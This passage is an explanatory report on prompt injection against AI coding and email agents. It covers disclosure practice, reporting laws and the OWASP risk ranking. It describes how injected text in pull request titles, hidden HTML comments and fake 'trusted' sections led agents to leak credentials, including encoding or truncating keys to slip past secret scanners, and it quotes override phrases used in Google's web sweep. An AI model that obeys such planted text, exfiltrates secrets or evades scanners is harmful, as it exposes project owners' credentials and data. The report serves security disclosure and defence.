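GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. On a public project, anyone can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub Actions can respond by running an automated job, which some projects use to start an AI agent. The agent then reads a stranger's text on a machine that also holds the project's credentials, such as the key used to bill the project for using the model.

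On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three of these agents, two of them tested with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. In the post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control* (2026) reproduces, Guan named the method "Comment and Control" because the instructions and the stolen credentials both travel through GitHub, which means the attacker needs no server.

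Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security problems. Guan put instructions in a pull request's title, and Claude ran the `ps` command, which listed the machine's running programs and their settings, including credentials. Claude then posted the credentials in a comment as a "security finding". An attacker could also collect them from the job's log, where, as Guan pointed out, ordinary users seldom look.

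The attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action added a fake section of "trusted" content to the end of an issue, which led Gemini to publish its own key in a comment. GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected, because GitHub filtered credentials out of the agent's command environment, scanned its work for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display, and a user then had to assign the harmless-looking issue to Copilot. The agent read the credentials from another program that the filter did not cover, encoded them so that the scanner would not recognise them, and saved them in a file in a new pull request. The network restrictions did not stop this, because Copilot has to send its work to GitHub.

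Guan's post describes no real victims. GitHub also withholds credentials by default from jobs started by pull requests from outside copies of a project, so many projects would have been safe from that version of the attack.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The table lists their responses.

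| Company | Bounty | Position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical severity, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked `ps` and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | A known limitation of the design | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

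Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and paid the bounty in November, after raising the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. GitHub closed the report it received, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with code from Copilot showing that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March.

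The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE when the attacks became public. Security teams use software that checks their systems against the CVE catalogue, and that software would not have warned a team running an old version of one of the affected tools. Anthropic's documentation did warn of the general risk, but a user would have had to go back and read it.

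The changes were also partial. Guan noted that another standard command would produce the same information as `ps`, but told SecurityWeek that this was not a tested bypass of Anthropic's fix. Two weeks after Guan's post, Microsoft reported to Anthropic that a related product, Claude Code Action, could leak its key through the tool it used to read files. In its injected text, Microsoft presented the task as a compliance review and told Claude to cut off the first seven characters of the key so that GitHub's scanner would not recognise it. Anthropic fixed this flaw within six days. Microsoft's account does not mention a CVE.

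### The CVEs assigned by August 2026

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Press coverage linked the work to two real CVEs, but neither describes the attacks that Guan had published.

The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, concerns a list of websites that Claude Code could visit without asking the user. The list included all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish files and see how often people download them. An attacker could publish a set of files there, make a hijacked agent download some of them in a pattern that encoded a password, and work out the password from the download counts. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* lists this CVE beside a risk of remote code execution, in which an outsider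 runs programs on the victim's machine, but the official record covers only the data leak, which it scores 6 out of 10. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*, Anthropic published its own advisory on 13 June, ten days before the CVE appeared.

The other record, the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), concerns CVE-2026-12537 and has the maximum score of 10. Google had published an advisory two months earlier, on 24 April, which OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces. The advisory describes two problems:

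- Gemini CLI automatically trusted the settings files in a project's folder when it ran without a person present. A stranger could submit a malicious settings file and run commands on the machine without having to persuade the model of anything.
- In one mode, Gemini CLI ignored the user's list of permitted commands. An agent allowed to run only a harmless command could run any command, so an attacker could take over the machine through prompt injection.

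The CVE record describes only the settings file. The Claude Code record mentions "untrusted content" but not "prompt injection". A search of the catalogue's descriptions for "prompt injection" would therefore find neither record, even though both companies had disclosed the flaws.

Anthropic thus supported a CVE for a medium-severity flaw after issuing none for a flaw it had rated critical. One possible reason is that the list of approved websites contained a specific error, which Anthropic could correct in a numbered version. Guan's attack, by contrast, worked because the agent had powerful tools and read text from strangers, and blocking one command did not change that. Anthropic's practice may also have changed between the two cases. The company has since appointed a head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek.

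### How CVE rules fit AI products

Many software vendors can assign CVEs, usually for flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the vendor the first opportunity to assign a CVE. They recommend disclosing a flaw and assigning it a CVE if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. They forbid refusing a CVE merely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. Still, several features of AI products make it easier for a vendor to decide that no CVE is needed.

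Many AI products run on the vendor's servers, so customers have nothing to install when the vendor fixes a flaw. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that from 2019, the CVE rules allowed a cloud flaw to receive a public identifier only if customers or other companies had to act. Researchers objected to the resulting lack of disclosure. TechTarget quotes one at the security company Tenable who complained that Microsoft had fixed a cloud flaw without telling Tenable and had played down its severity.

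Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) introduced a new class of CVEs for cloud services. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to issue them for critical flaws even when customers don't need to do anything. Microsoft was still issuing them in May 2026, when Security Point Break (2026) reported a CVE with a score of 10 for a flaw in Azure DevOps. Google Cloud announced a similar policy in November 2024.

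EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, received a CVE (CVE-2025-32711) under Microsoft's policy in June 2025. Aim Labs found that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers. It said that no customers had been affected and that none needed to act.

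EchoLeak shows that a vendor can issue a CVE for prompt injection in a hosted product. But Microsoft's commitment to issue CVEs covers only flaws it rates critical, so the flaw that left entries out of Copilot's audit log did not get one.

Hosted products may also have no version number visible to customers. The CVE rules allow a record to identify affected products by date instead, and they provide a label for products that exist only as hosted services. A vendor could therefore write that a flaw affected its assistant until 5 May. An end date is harder to name if retraining the model only reduced the attack's success rate from one in two attempts to one in fifty. When a fix is incomplete, the rules let an assigner treat the remaining flaw as new or keep it under the existing CVE.

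A vendor can also argue that the product behaved as designed. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly by whether it allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Anthropic said its review tool was not hardened against prompt injection, and GitHub said the exposure was a known result of its design. Both positions suggest that the companies had promised no protection. Guan replied that GitHub had built a filter to keep credentials from the agent, so it evidently had such a policy.

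The rules give vendors some support by advising against treating a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. So an injection classifier's failure to catch a reworded email would probably not qualify for a CVE. The same may be true of GitHub's secret scanner, which missed credentials once Copilot had encoded them. The filter that left the same credentials readable in another program seems more likely to have a specific flaw.

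A vendor's refusal does not have to be final. Once a flaw is public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond to a request for a CVE, after which a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. The August 2026 rules also made it easier to get a CVE for an unpublished flaw. If the vendor agrees that the flaw exists but declines to assign a CVE, the researcher can ask another organisation without opening a formal dispute. A vendor loses its right to decide first if it accepts CVE requests only on terms that restrict publication.

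The CVE Program has also begun a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. Participants must assign a CVE to every qualifying public disclosure, whatever its severity. The requirement does not cover flaws that a company fixes without telling anyone.

### Vendors' reasons for silence

The reason vendors usually give publicly for not announcing a cloud flaw is that customers don't need to take any action. But customers may still need to check what happened before the fix, and a late notice may reach them after their logs have expired.

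In the Comment and Control case, users could update old versions, remove tools the agent did not need, replace exposed credentials and look for hidden text in issues they had already assigned to Copilot. Guan recommended that users permit only the tools an agent needs, because a list of forbidden commands will always be incomplete.

Vendors can also argue that publishing the details of an attack helps attackers. Many disclosure policies include a period of secrecy while the vendor prepares a fix. With ordinary software, publication becomes less dangerous as customers install the update. Prompt injection often has no complete fix, so criminals may still be able to use a published attack after making small changes to it. But this also makes it more important to warn users, since no update will fully protect them.

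A vendor can give a useful warning without publishing an attack. In its April advisory, Google named prompt injection as a risk, explained which settings were dangerous and asked users to review their automated jobs, but didn't include any malicious text. The danger of helping attackers is therefore a good reason to withhold an attack's exact wording for a time, but a weaker reason to publish nothing.

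Commercial interests probably matter too, although none of the three companies gave them as a reason. An advisory may make a product look less safe than a competitor's product that has the same weakness but no advisory. It may also hurt sales, because the most effective advice is often to restrict what an agent can do unsupervised, which is largely what makes agents useful. If a customer later sues, a dated notice could help them prove when the vendor knew of the problem. Most advisories also tell readers which version to install, but a company that has only made an attack less likely can't offer a version that fully fixes the problem.

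The Next Web gives a less calculated reason for not disclosing flaws in AI agents, which is that companies have no established procedure for doing so. This may explain some of the confusion over what counts as a vulnerability, but it explains less about Anthropic's decision, because the company had already assigned a severity score and changed the code.

### Pressure to disclose

Bounty programmes encourage researchers to tell vendors about flaws, but they do not ensure that vendors tell customers. The bounties in the Comment and Control case were small for flaws that could expose a project's credentials. Many researchers probably value publicity more than the bounty, and they get it only by publishing. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* covers the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who published flaws in OpenHands, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot on three successive days in August 2025.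 The Copilot flaw had a CVE.

Security companies have similar motives. Mitchell (2026), in *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat*, reported Novee's findings before the company had presented them. grith's *They Hacked Claude, Gemini, and Copilot (And No One Told You)* (2026) used the Comment and Control story to collect registrations for a security product that was not yet on sale. Microsoft acted as both a vendor and a security company, since its security researchers publicised a flaw in Anthropic's product shortly after its subsidiary GitHub settled Guan's report without an advisory. These companies gain from making the danger sound large, but vendors and other researchers can test a published flaw.

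A large company might refuse to buy an assistant unless the vendor promises in its contract to report security incidents promptly. Such a promise would help after a theft that the vendor had detected, but it might not cover a flaw that nobody is known to have used. A small accounts department on a standard plan would have little power to negotiate one.

The pressure to disclose applies much more to flaws than to attacks. Researchers can test an assistant on their own accounts, but they cannot read other customers' logs to find victims. A security company hired to investigate a theft may see those logs, but its client will usually expect confidentiality. A vendor should therefore expect someone else to find and publish a flaw it hides, but it may be able to keep an attack secret indefinitely.

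There is some evidence that vendors do not always stay silent when they can. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing accounts of break-ins by their own agents, and Anthropic's included cases that the affected organisations had not noticed. The break-ins involved the companies' own tests and internal use, so they do not show how a vendor would treat an attack on a paying customer.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

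Notices about flaws often say that no attacks using them are known. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities*, for example, reports that Microsoft said it knew of no attacks using three cloud flaws it had found in its own tests. Such a statement is useful only if readers know which records the vendor searched, what period they covered and whether they would show an attack.

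A report of no known exploits does not always mean that anyone searched for them. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports no known exploits of Comment and Control, and also lists the status of the fixes as unconfirmed. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* says only that no "widespread" exploitation of the Black Hat flaws was confirmed, which would be true even if there had been a few victims. The Next Web, by contrast, refers to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but does not identify a victim or a source for this.

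The official CVE records for Claude Code and Gemini CLI both contain the entry "Exploitation: none", which helps security teams decide what to fix first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it 31 minutes after the Claude Code record appeared and 15 minutes after the Gemini CLI one. Nobody could have examined the affected users' logs in that time, and the agency would not normally have access to them.

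The Claude Code flaw shows how hard a proper search could be. The evidence of an attack would be spread among several parties:

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the model | Anthropic, normally for up to 30 days for developers | The injected text and the agent's requests |
| Agent's history | The user, if the user kept it | Much the same |
| Download requests | Hugging Face | Visits to the attacker's files, but not the stolen data's owner |
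| Issue or web page | Its host | The injected text, unless the attacker removed it |

The affected versions were released over more than a year. If Anthropic had searched 30 days of stored text when it fixed the flaw, the search would have covered less than a tenth of that time. Programmers download files from Hugging Face for ordinary reasons, so a search for visits to the site would return mostly legitimate work. To identify an attack, an investigator would need to find the injected text or recognise a strange pattern of downloads.

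How informative an unsuccessful search is depends on how likely it was to find an attack if one had happened. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that someone exploited a flaw. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such an attack, finding nothing should reduce the estimate to about 2%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. A company could truthfully report "no evidence of exploitation" in either case.

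GitHub would have been better able to search for victims of the Copilot attack, because the whole attack took place on its own site. It could have looked for issues with hidden comments that users had assigned to Copilot, then for large encoded files in the pull requests that followed. Microsoft found hidden instructions of this kind in public projects, so a search can at least find attempts. None of the responses that Guan quotes from Anthropic, Google or GitHub mentions a search for earlier victims.

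## What victims must report and what incident databases count

Once the company knows that the white text caused the theft, it must work out whom it has to tell.

### Six reporting laws

None of the main reporting laws in the European Union or the United States mentions prompt injection. A company's duties depend on its industry, the data it lost and the harm that followed. The table sets out six of these duties.

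| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Must the report name the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | No | The nature of the breach, but not its technical cause |
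| NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law for important industries | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, severe financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a month more for the final report | National response team or authority | Usually not | Yes, the likely threat or root cause, in the final report |
| DORA, the EU's law on computer risks in finance | A major computer incident at a bank, insurer or other financial company | Four hours after the company classes it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware | Financial supervisor | Only in anonymous totals | Yes, in the final report |
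| US securities rules | An incident that a listed company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes | Nature, scope, timing and impact, but little technical detail |
| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | No | Yes, the weaknesses and methods used, where applicable |
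| EU AI Act, serious incidents | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and the widest harms | Market surveillance authority, from the system's provider | No | A likely link between the system and the harm, which the provider must then investigate |

Only the SEC rule routinely makes individual incidents public, and it lets the company leave out how the attack worked. Under the laws that require a cause, victims report it to authorities that normally keep it confidential. A hijack could therefore be fully reported under three of these laws without being added to the public count of prompt injection attacks.

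Some of the six rules are still unsettled. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending its reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only when the risk to people is high. DORA has applied since January 2025. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and many missed the deadline. The SEC rule took effect in December 2023, and American banking associations asked the SEC to repeal it in May 2025. CIRCIA dates from 2022, but companies don't have to report until a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. The AI Act's serious-incident rule was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission has proposed postponing the main rules for those systems.

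Two American state laws also set short reporting deadlines, 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act and 15 days under California's SB 53, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Both laws require developers to report incidents involving frontier models, the most advanced ones, so neither would require a report from a company whose assistant emailed three contracts to a thief.

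### Which duties the leaked contracts create

Suppose the company is an unlisted furniture maker in the EU with 200 employees. DORA does not apply because the company is not a financial one. The two American federal rules do not apply either. Its assistant summarises email, which the AI Act does not class as high-risk. NIS2 covers makers of machinery, vehicles and electronics, but not furniture makers.

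The GDPR still applies, because supply contracts contain some personal data, such as the names and work phone numbers of the people who signed them. If that is all, the company could reasonably decide that the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would then have to keep an internal record of the breach but would not have to notify the authority. But if a contract gives the home address and bank account of a carpenter who works alone, the company should probably notify the authority.

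The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, not when the theft occurs. European regulators consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. The supplier's complaint on 17 September might not meet that standard, but finding the 9.14 message with its three attachments would. At that point the investigator would know where the contracts went but not why. The company could first report that documents were emailed to an unauthorised recipient and send more information later. The law does not require the company to add that an email contained hidden instructions, so the authority might well leave the case recorded as a misdirected email.

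Under NIS2, a machinery manufacturer would also have to judge whether leaked prices could cause it severe financial loss or cause its suppliers considerable damage, and careful lawyers might disagree about that. EU rules are more specific for cloud providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses. For them, an incident counts as significant if it could lead to the theft of the company's own trade secrets, which might include negotiated prices.

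The strongest duty to report may come from contracts. Supply contracts often have a confidentiality clause, and some require each side to tell the other promptly about a leak. The furniture maker would then have to notify each of the three suppliers, and its insurance policy might require it to notify the insurer too. These notices are private, and a company worried about being sued would have good reason to describe the cause in general terms.

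### A new duty for manufacturers

The assistant's vendor may also have a duty to report under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates products with digital components. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) explains that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn their national response team about actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Most of the rest of the act applies from December 2027.

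The furniture maker heard from its supplier six days after this duty began. If the furniture maker told the vendor about the hijack, the vendor would have to consider whether a criminal had exploited a vulnerability in its product. The vendor could argue that no report is due because the assistant worked as designed and the customer had chosen to let it send email. Constantin stresses that the act governs products and not how a company deploys an agent, and much of the danger in the accounts case came from deployment. The vendor could also argue that its assistant is purely an online service, which the act often leaves to other laws. Even if the vendor accepts the duty, it reports to officials, so the first effect may be that governments learn of attacks the public does not.

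### How often victims report cybercrime

A company with no legal duty to report an attack can decide whether to tell anyone. No good survey covers victims of prompt injection, but several cover cybercrime and fraud more generally.

The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024* covered 2,000 businesses. Half had identified a cyber breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and 34% of those had reported the most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation, which could mean their IT supplier. The survey defined attacks broadly, counting phishing emails even if nobody was fooled, and most of the affected businesses had received them. Canada's national statistics office used a narrower definition in its survey for 2017, which covered businesses with at least ten employees. About 10% of the businesses that a security incident had actually affected told the police.

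Individuals report at similar rates. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which interviews tens of thousands of people, has repeatedly found that victims report fewer than one in seven frauds, online or offline, to the police or the national fraud reporting centre. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that fewer than one in ten victims of identity theft in 2014 went to the police, while far more contacted their bank or card company.

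These surveys cannot justify multiplying the known prompt injection cases by three or by ten, because respondents can report only crimes they know about. The clerk who received a normal summary would have answered "no" to every question about cyberattacks until September. After a concealed hijack that nobody ever discovered, the clerk would always answer "no". The surveys measure the loss at the fourth of the five steps, reporting, but not the losses at the first three.

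Even for known attacks, the reporting rate for prompt injection could be higher or lower than the rates for phishing and card fraud. A company might report the theft of three contracts but not a phishing email that everyone ignored. But people report card fraud to their bank partly because the bank can refund them. In the American survey, nearly half of the victims learned of the crime because a financial institution contacted them about suspicious activity. A company with a hijacked assistant has no obvious equivalent of the bank to detect the theft or reward it for reporting.

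### What goes into the public databases

Anyone counting attacks has to rely on public databases, most of which were not designed for that. The table describes five that cover AI products and shows whether the accounts theft would appear in each.

| Database | What receives an entry | Would the theft appear? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a product | No, though the flaw might |
| GitHub Security Advisories | A flaw in software, mostly open-source packages | No, though a flaw in an open-source component might |
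| OSV | A flaw in open-source software, often copied from other databases | No, for the same reason |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy involving AI or automation, mostly from press reports | Only if somebody published it |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm from an AI system in use, with published reports as evidence | Only if somebody published it |

The first three record flaws, whether or not anyone has been harmed. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE but no known victims. The accounts theft would not get an entry for the harm to its victim. At most, the vendor would request a CVE for the weakness that the attack exploited.

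The other two databases do record harm, but their editors depend on someone else to make it public first. They are therefore likely to overrepresent harm that journalists can easily see and explain, such as a legal case that a chatbot invented and that ended up in a court filing. A hijacked assistant's actions are harder to see because they are recorded in a private log.

### The OWASP ranking

OWASP's list of the top ten risks to applications built on language models is the most prominent attempt to compare such records with expert opinion. The 2023 and 2025 editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. The edition published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026) also used incident data. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project's founder, Steve Wilson, said this was the first time there had been enough data to influence the list.

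The project collected 7,714 records. They came from CVE, GitHub Security Advisories, OSV and AIAAIC, according to the blog of RockCyber, project co-lead Rock Lambros's company. Automatic classifiers sorted 6,639 of the records into risk categories, but the other 1,075 (14%) were too vague. OWASP calls all the records incidents, but three of the four sources list software flaws, so many of the "incidents" may never have harmed anyone. The same flaw can also appear in all three, which would inflate the total unless someone merged the duplicates.

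The expert vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should be able to move a risk somewhat but not overturn the practitioners' judgement. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and other summaries give the resulting ranking.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Vote compared with incident data |
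|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | First in the vote, twelfth in the data |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Agree |
| 3 | Excessive agency (too many tools, permissions or decisions left to the model) | 6 | Largely agree |
| 4 | Supply chain (compromised models, data or components) | 3 | |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (runaway use and cost) | 10 | |
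| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the data |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (leaks of the model's instructions and settings) | 7, under another name | |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system searches stored text) | 8 | |
| 10 | Improper output handling (unsafe use of what the model writes) | 5 | |

Prompt injection could come twelfth because the project compared more candidate risks than the ten it published. Its first place in the final list is a little puzzling, because a simple weighted average of its two ranks would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and a risk that came second in both would have a better score of 2. OWASP may have weighted underlying scores instead of ranks. According to Invicti, prompt injection stayed first mainly because OWASP believed good defences had kept its incident count low. If Invicti is right, the final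 ranking already includes one interpretation of the disagreement between the two ranks and can't be used as evidence for that interpretation.

Accounts also differ on how many people voted. ReversingLabs and Invicti cite the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, and OWASP's September announcement says that hundreds of experts contributed to the edition. Lambros says roughly 29 people took the survey. Perhaps hundreds helped write and review the document while a much smaller group ranked the risks. In a vote of 29, a few people who had spent the year on prompt injection could noticeably shift the result, though it can still be informative.

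### How well the two rankings agree

The project measured the overall agreement between the vote and the data with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each sort the same 20 risks into ten serious and ten minor ones. If they sorted at random, they would agree on about ten. If they agree on 12, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

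RockCyber reports the same result, 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57. In the example with 20 risks, the ends of the interval would correspond to agreement on about eight and about 16 of the 20. The data are therefore compatible with unrelated rankings and with rankings that agree moderately well. The interval is probably so wide because there are few categories of risk to compare. Classifying another 6,000 incidents would make the incident ranking more exact without adding any categories.

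Kappa also describes the list as a whole. It cannot show whether the experts or the records are wrong about prompt injection, and Lambros doesn't claim it can. He compares the vote and the data to two witnesses who contradict each other.

He advises companies to spend first on the risks where the practitioners' votes and the records agree, because he considers the two independent evidence. They may be less independent than he suggests, because the practitioners who voted read CVEs and news about AI failures for work, and some of the agreement could come from that reading.

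### One theft under four headings

Part of the disagreement comes from how people sort incidents. OWASP's categories describe different parts of an attack. Prompt injection is a method of attack, excessive agency is a condition that lets an attack do damage, and sensitive information disclosure is a result. One attack can involve all three, and its category may depend on who writes the report.

| Who writes the report | What they emphasise | OWASP category |
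|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | Three confidential contracts reached a stranger | Sensitive information disclosure |
| IT manager | An assistant that only had to read email could also send it | Excessive agency |
| Software buyer, if the instructions came with a third-party mail connector | The company installed a component it should not have trusted | Supply chain |
| Investigator with a full trajectory log | White text in an email caused the tool calls | Prompt injection |

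The first three labels would be accurate. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, summarises OWASP's definition of sensitive information disclosure as covering data that leaves through a tool call as well as data in the model's answer. Excessive agency applies whatever made the model misbehave, so the IT manager could file the case correctly without knowing about the white text. Respan's examples include an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send email, which is almost exactly the accounts assistant's situation.

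In the supply-chain version, suppose the accounts department had downloaded a connector that links the assistant to its mail system, and the connector's description contained the hidden instructions. The assistant would read the description, follow the instructions and send the contracts. Someone would probably file the case as a malicious component, even though the attack worked by prompt injection. A malicious connector can also steal data without any injected text, and the two thefts could look the same to the victim. Help Net Security describes one such connector, postmark-mcp, whose maker released 15 clean versions to build trust and then added a line of code that sent data out.

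Misinformation is a fifth possible label. OWASP's definition includes incomplete output that appears credible enough to influence a decision, which fits the summary that left out the theft. OWASP also announced a separate top ten for agents in December 2025, and Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists.

Someone can accurately report a data theft that began with a prompt injection as a data leak, but a database that allows only one category per incident won't count it as a prompt injection. It would be better for databases to record how the attacker got in, the permissions involved and the harm in separate fields. Researchers could then count the theft once under each field, and entries marked "unknown" for how the attacker got in would at least show how many cases might have begun with an injection.

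Public records of AI flaws already have this problem. The CVE description of Claude Code's download-count flaw never mentions prompt injection, so a classifier that relied on the description could easily treat the flaw as a data leak.

### Three explanations for twelfth place

OWASP attributes the low count of injection exploits to successful defence. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the project as saying that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", which it calls a defence effect. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs much the same, and Invicti concludes that the low count shows that defences are working.

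This is a weak explanation for a ranking based largely on flaws, though it may be true of attacks. When security researchers pay more attention to a type of flaw, they usually find and publish more examples of it. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the data. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. This fits with a defence effect only if most of the protection comes from outside the model, such as from limits on what agents can do.

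Companies' own logs would provide better evidence for the defence effect. If defences stop most attacks, those logs should contain many blocked attempts. Companies with weak controls should also record more hijacks per agent than companies with strong ones, provided that both keep equally good logs. That condition is hard to meet, because a company that neglects its controls has probably neglected its logs too.

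A CVE describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, and prompt injection seldom fits that description. Lambros therefore thinks its twelfth place reflects what the catalogue covers more than how dangerous prompt injection is.

The vendors issued no CVEs for the Comment and Control attacks, which supports him. A second OWASP report, on agents, also supports him. According to Help Net Security, the report links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on the agent list and cites CVEs, vendor notices or breach reports for nearly every category. Claude Code had 22 security advisories, and the workflow platform n8n had 57. These totals include all kinds of flaws, but they show that flaws in agents do get catalogued, possibly under other headings.

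Researchers could test Lambros's explanation fairly easily by drawing a few hundred of the 6,639 classified records at random, reading the full technical account of each, and counting how many attacks could begin with injected text. If prompt injection rose from twelfth place to near the top, he would be right about the categories. If it stayed near twelfth, either the catalogues would be missing such flaws altogether or there would be fewer of them than the experts think.

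Misinformation offers a partial check on both explanations, because it ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the data. Patel argues that wrong answers now feed directly into other software and cause more damage than practitioners realise. Visibility could explain the gap equally well. Misinformation is the risk victims can most easily see, since somebody eventually reads a wrong answer and can recognise it as wrong without a log or an investigator. Concealed hijacks are the hardest for victims to see, because detecting them takes both, and they ranked low in the records.

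The remaining explanation is that criminals seldom use prompt injection. They may find stolen passwords and ordinary phishing easier, or they may not yet know which companies have agents worth attacking. The OWASP data can neither support nor refute this, because most of its sources would look the same whether criminals had hijacked ten agents or ten thousand. If defences are blocking attacks, successful hijacks would also be rare, but this is less reassuring because they would become common wherever the defences were missing.

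Of the three explanations, Lambros's probably accounts for most of the gap between first and twelfth place, because it follows from what the databases accept. It explains why a catalogue of flaws contains little prompt injection, but it doesn't show how many thefts there have been. To learn whether attacks are rare, researchers have to look for them where they would occur, in web pages, emails and the logs of working agents. Finding few hijacks in complete logs from many ordinary companies would be strong evidence that attacks are rare.

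## What searches for real attacks have found

Several teams have looked for prompt injections that people other than researchers have placed where agents may read them. Most searched the public web, which they could do without permission. Email companies and AI providers can also search private messages and conversations, where an attack like the one on the accounts assistant would take place.

### Google's sweep of the public web

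In April 2026 Google published results from a search of Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. The archive consists mostly of static English-language pages, such as blogs and forums. It leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers.

Software first searched for pages containing common injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI" or "ignore" followed by "instructions". Google's Gemini model then classified each phrase by its purpose and by whether it fitted the surrounding text, which removed many articles about prompt injection. Finally, people checked the results.

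Much of what remained was harmless or self-interested. One site had hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Other site owners wanted assistants to add context to a summary, recommend their business over others, or stay away from their sites. One owner tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

The search also found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete files. The one attempted theft that Google reproduces is a website author's experiment. The deletion commands could have wiped a user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to work. Google found no significant use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Criminals could have copied those methods for free, so the lack of significant use is reasonable evidence that few people were attempting serious theft through ordinary web pages.

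The company compared archives from November 2025 and February 2026 and found that the malicious category had grown by 32%. It did not publish the counts, and a 32% rise could easily be chance if the counts were small, such as an increase from 25 pages to 33.

Google acknowledges that its search might miss uncommon wording. This limitation is serious if OpenAI is right that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. An email as ordinary as the one about "restructuring materials" may contain none of the usual phrases.

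### What the injected text was for

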